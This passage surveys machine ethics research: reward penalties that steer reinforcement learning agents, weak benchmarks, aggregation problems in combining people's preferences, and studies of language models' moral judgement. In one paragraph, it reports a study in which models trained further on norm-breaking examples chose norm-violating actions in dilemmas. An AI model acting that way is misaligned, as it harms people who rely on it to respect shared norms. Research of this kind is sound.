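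Machine ethicists also teach newcomers. Scallan (2026) reports on a tutorial called Formal Ethical Agents and Robots in *Don't fear, the machine ethicists are here*. The word "Formal" suggests the logical methods that Bringsjord's team proposed at Arlington and the Liverpool group later used to check its robots.

### A small field between two larger ones

In their 2024 review, Vishwanath and colleagues called machine ethics "not a very large area of research" and said its position between AI alignment and AI ethics was not very precise. Because researchers used terms such as "machine ethics", "roboethics" and "value alignment" interchangeably, the reviewers searched for reinforcement learning papers that used any of eight such terms. They kept 62 of the 605 results according to their introduction, but 48 according to their account of the selection.

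Most of the researchers changed the reward that the machine learns from. In one game, an agent must get past some rubbish to reach its goal. It can throw the rubbish at another agent or take it to a bin. Suppose the goal is worth 10 points and each step costs 1. If the agent reaches the goal in 5 steps by throwing the rubbish and in 9 by using the bin, it scores 5 for throwing and 1 for using the bin. A penalty of more than 4 for throwing makes the agent use the bin. If the bin were further away and using it took 20 steps, the penalty would have to be more than 15.

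Someone therefore has to choose the size of the penalty, which decides how much trouble the agent will take to be considerate. Ross likewise left the weights of his duties unspecified. Researchers were still working on this problem in 2024, when Benoît Alcaraz, Aleks Knoks and David Streit presented a way to estimate the weights of reasons by computer search at AIES, according to dblp's *AIES 2024*.

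The review also found that teams rarely tested their methods on the same tasks. They usually compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethics, which it should beat easily. One task was a version of Pac-Man in which eating the ghosts is wrong. These comparisons can show that a method has some effect, but not that it is better than another team's. Some tasks barely involved ethics, such as learning to cook meals that the robot's owner likes.

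Vishwanath and colleagues do use the older literature, taking their definition of machine ethics from the Andersons, but they date the first AAAI meeting to 2006 and call it a workshop.

### Language models and the original question

The question of how to make a machine behave ethically is now mostly about language models, which can discuss almost any dilemma. At AIES in 2025, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik put the two fields side by side in "Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment". An aggregation problem arises when people's separate views do not combine into a consistent whole. Suppose three relatives rank a care robot's options when a patient refuses medicine:

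| Relative | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Accept | Remind | Call the doctor |
| Ben | Remind | Call the doctor | Accept |
| Cleo | Call the doctor | Accept | Remind |

Two of the three prefer accepting to reminding, two prefer reminding to calling, and two prefer calling to accepting. Whatever the robot does, a majority would prefer that it did something else. A company that trains a language model on many people's preferences can face the same difficulty, so this is a problem for alignment as much as for machine ethics.

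Other researchers test the moral judgement of language models. Sachit Mahajan's 2025 AIES paper mapped how the models reason morally when safety principles conflict. For AIES 2026, Long Hoang Nguyen and colleagues trained models further on examples of people breaking norms, then gave them difficult dilemmas. According to the abstract in TUM's *The ii group has two papers accepted at the 9th AAAI/ACM Conference*, the models chose actions that departed from the norms. The result supports an old objection to bottom-up methods, that a machine that learns from human behaviour also learns from the bad examples.

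Machine learning conferences now publish machine ethics research too. Zhijing Jin, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues presented a study of 19 language models at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2025. They turned the Moral Machine's dilemmas into short texts in more than 100 languages and compared the models' choices with people's. How closely a model's choices matched people's varied with the language of the question. This is awkward for anyone who wants consistent moral advice from a model, though a model that matched the majority in every country would also be inconsistent.

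Kleiman-Weiner had also published a paper at the first AIES, on a computer model of everyday moral decisions. The study builds most directly on the Moral Machine, launched in 2016, and does not depend on the programs of 2005. A researcher can now test a model's moral judgement by asking it questions, without first choosing a logic or a list of duties, and so has less reason to read about MedEthEx. But anyone who wants to know why a model gave a particular answer may still wish for something like the Andersons' program, whose whole principle fitted on four lines.

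Work that aims to change models' behaviour is usually called alignment, which has its own track at AAAI's main conference. Companies have adopted a similar vocabulary. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) examined 424 articles published on OpenAI's website from 2015 to mid-2025. Only 16 (3.8%) contained "ethics" or a related word, and most of those used it once. The 2024 articles mentioned safety 687 times, risk 386 times, alignment 40 times and ethics 7 times. Among OpenAI's research publications, 17% contained "ethics" or a related word.

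These counts measure vocabulary, so they miss any attention OpenAI's staff give to ethical questions under other names. A researcher who trains a model to refuse to help with a burglary may call the work safety, although the Andersons would have called it machine ethics. Still, in a 2025 AIES keynote, Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher who works on machine ethics, worried about the change from "ethics" to "safety" and from "harm" to "risk". She warned that AI ethics might disappear from debates about responsible AI, and wanted researchers to ask why they need ethics as well as how to put its principles into practice.
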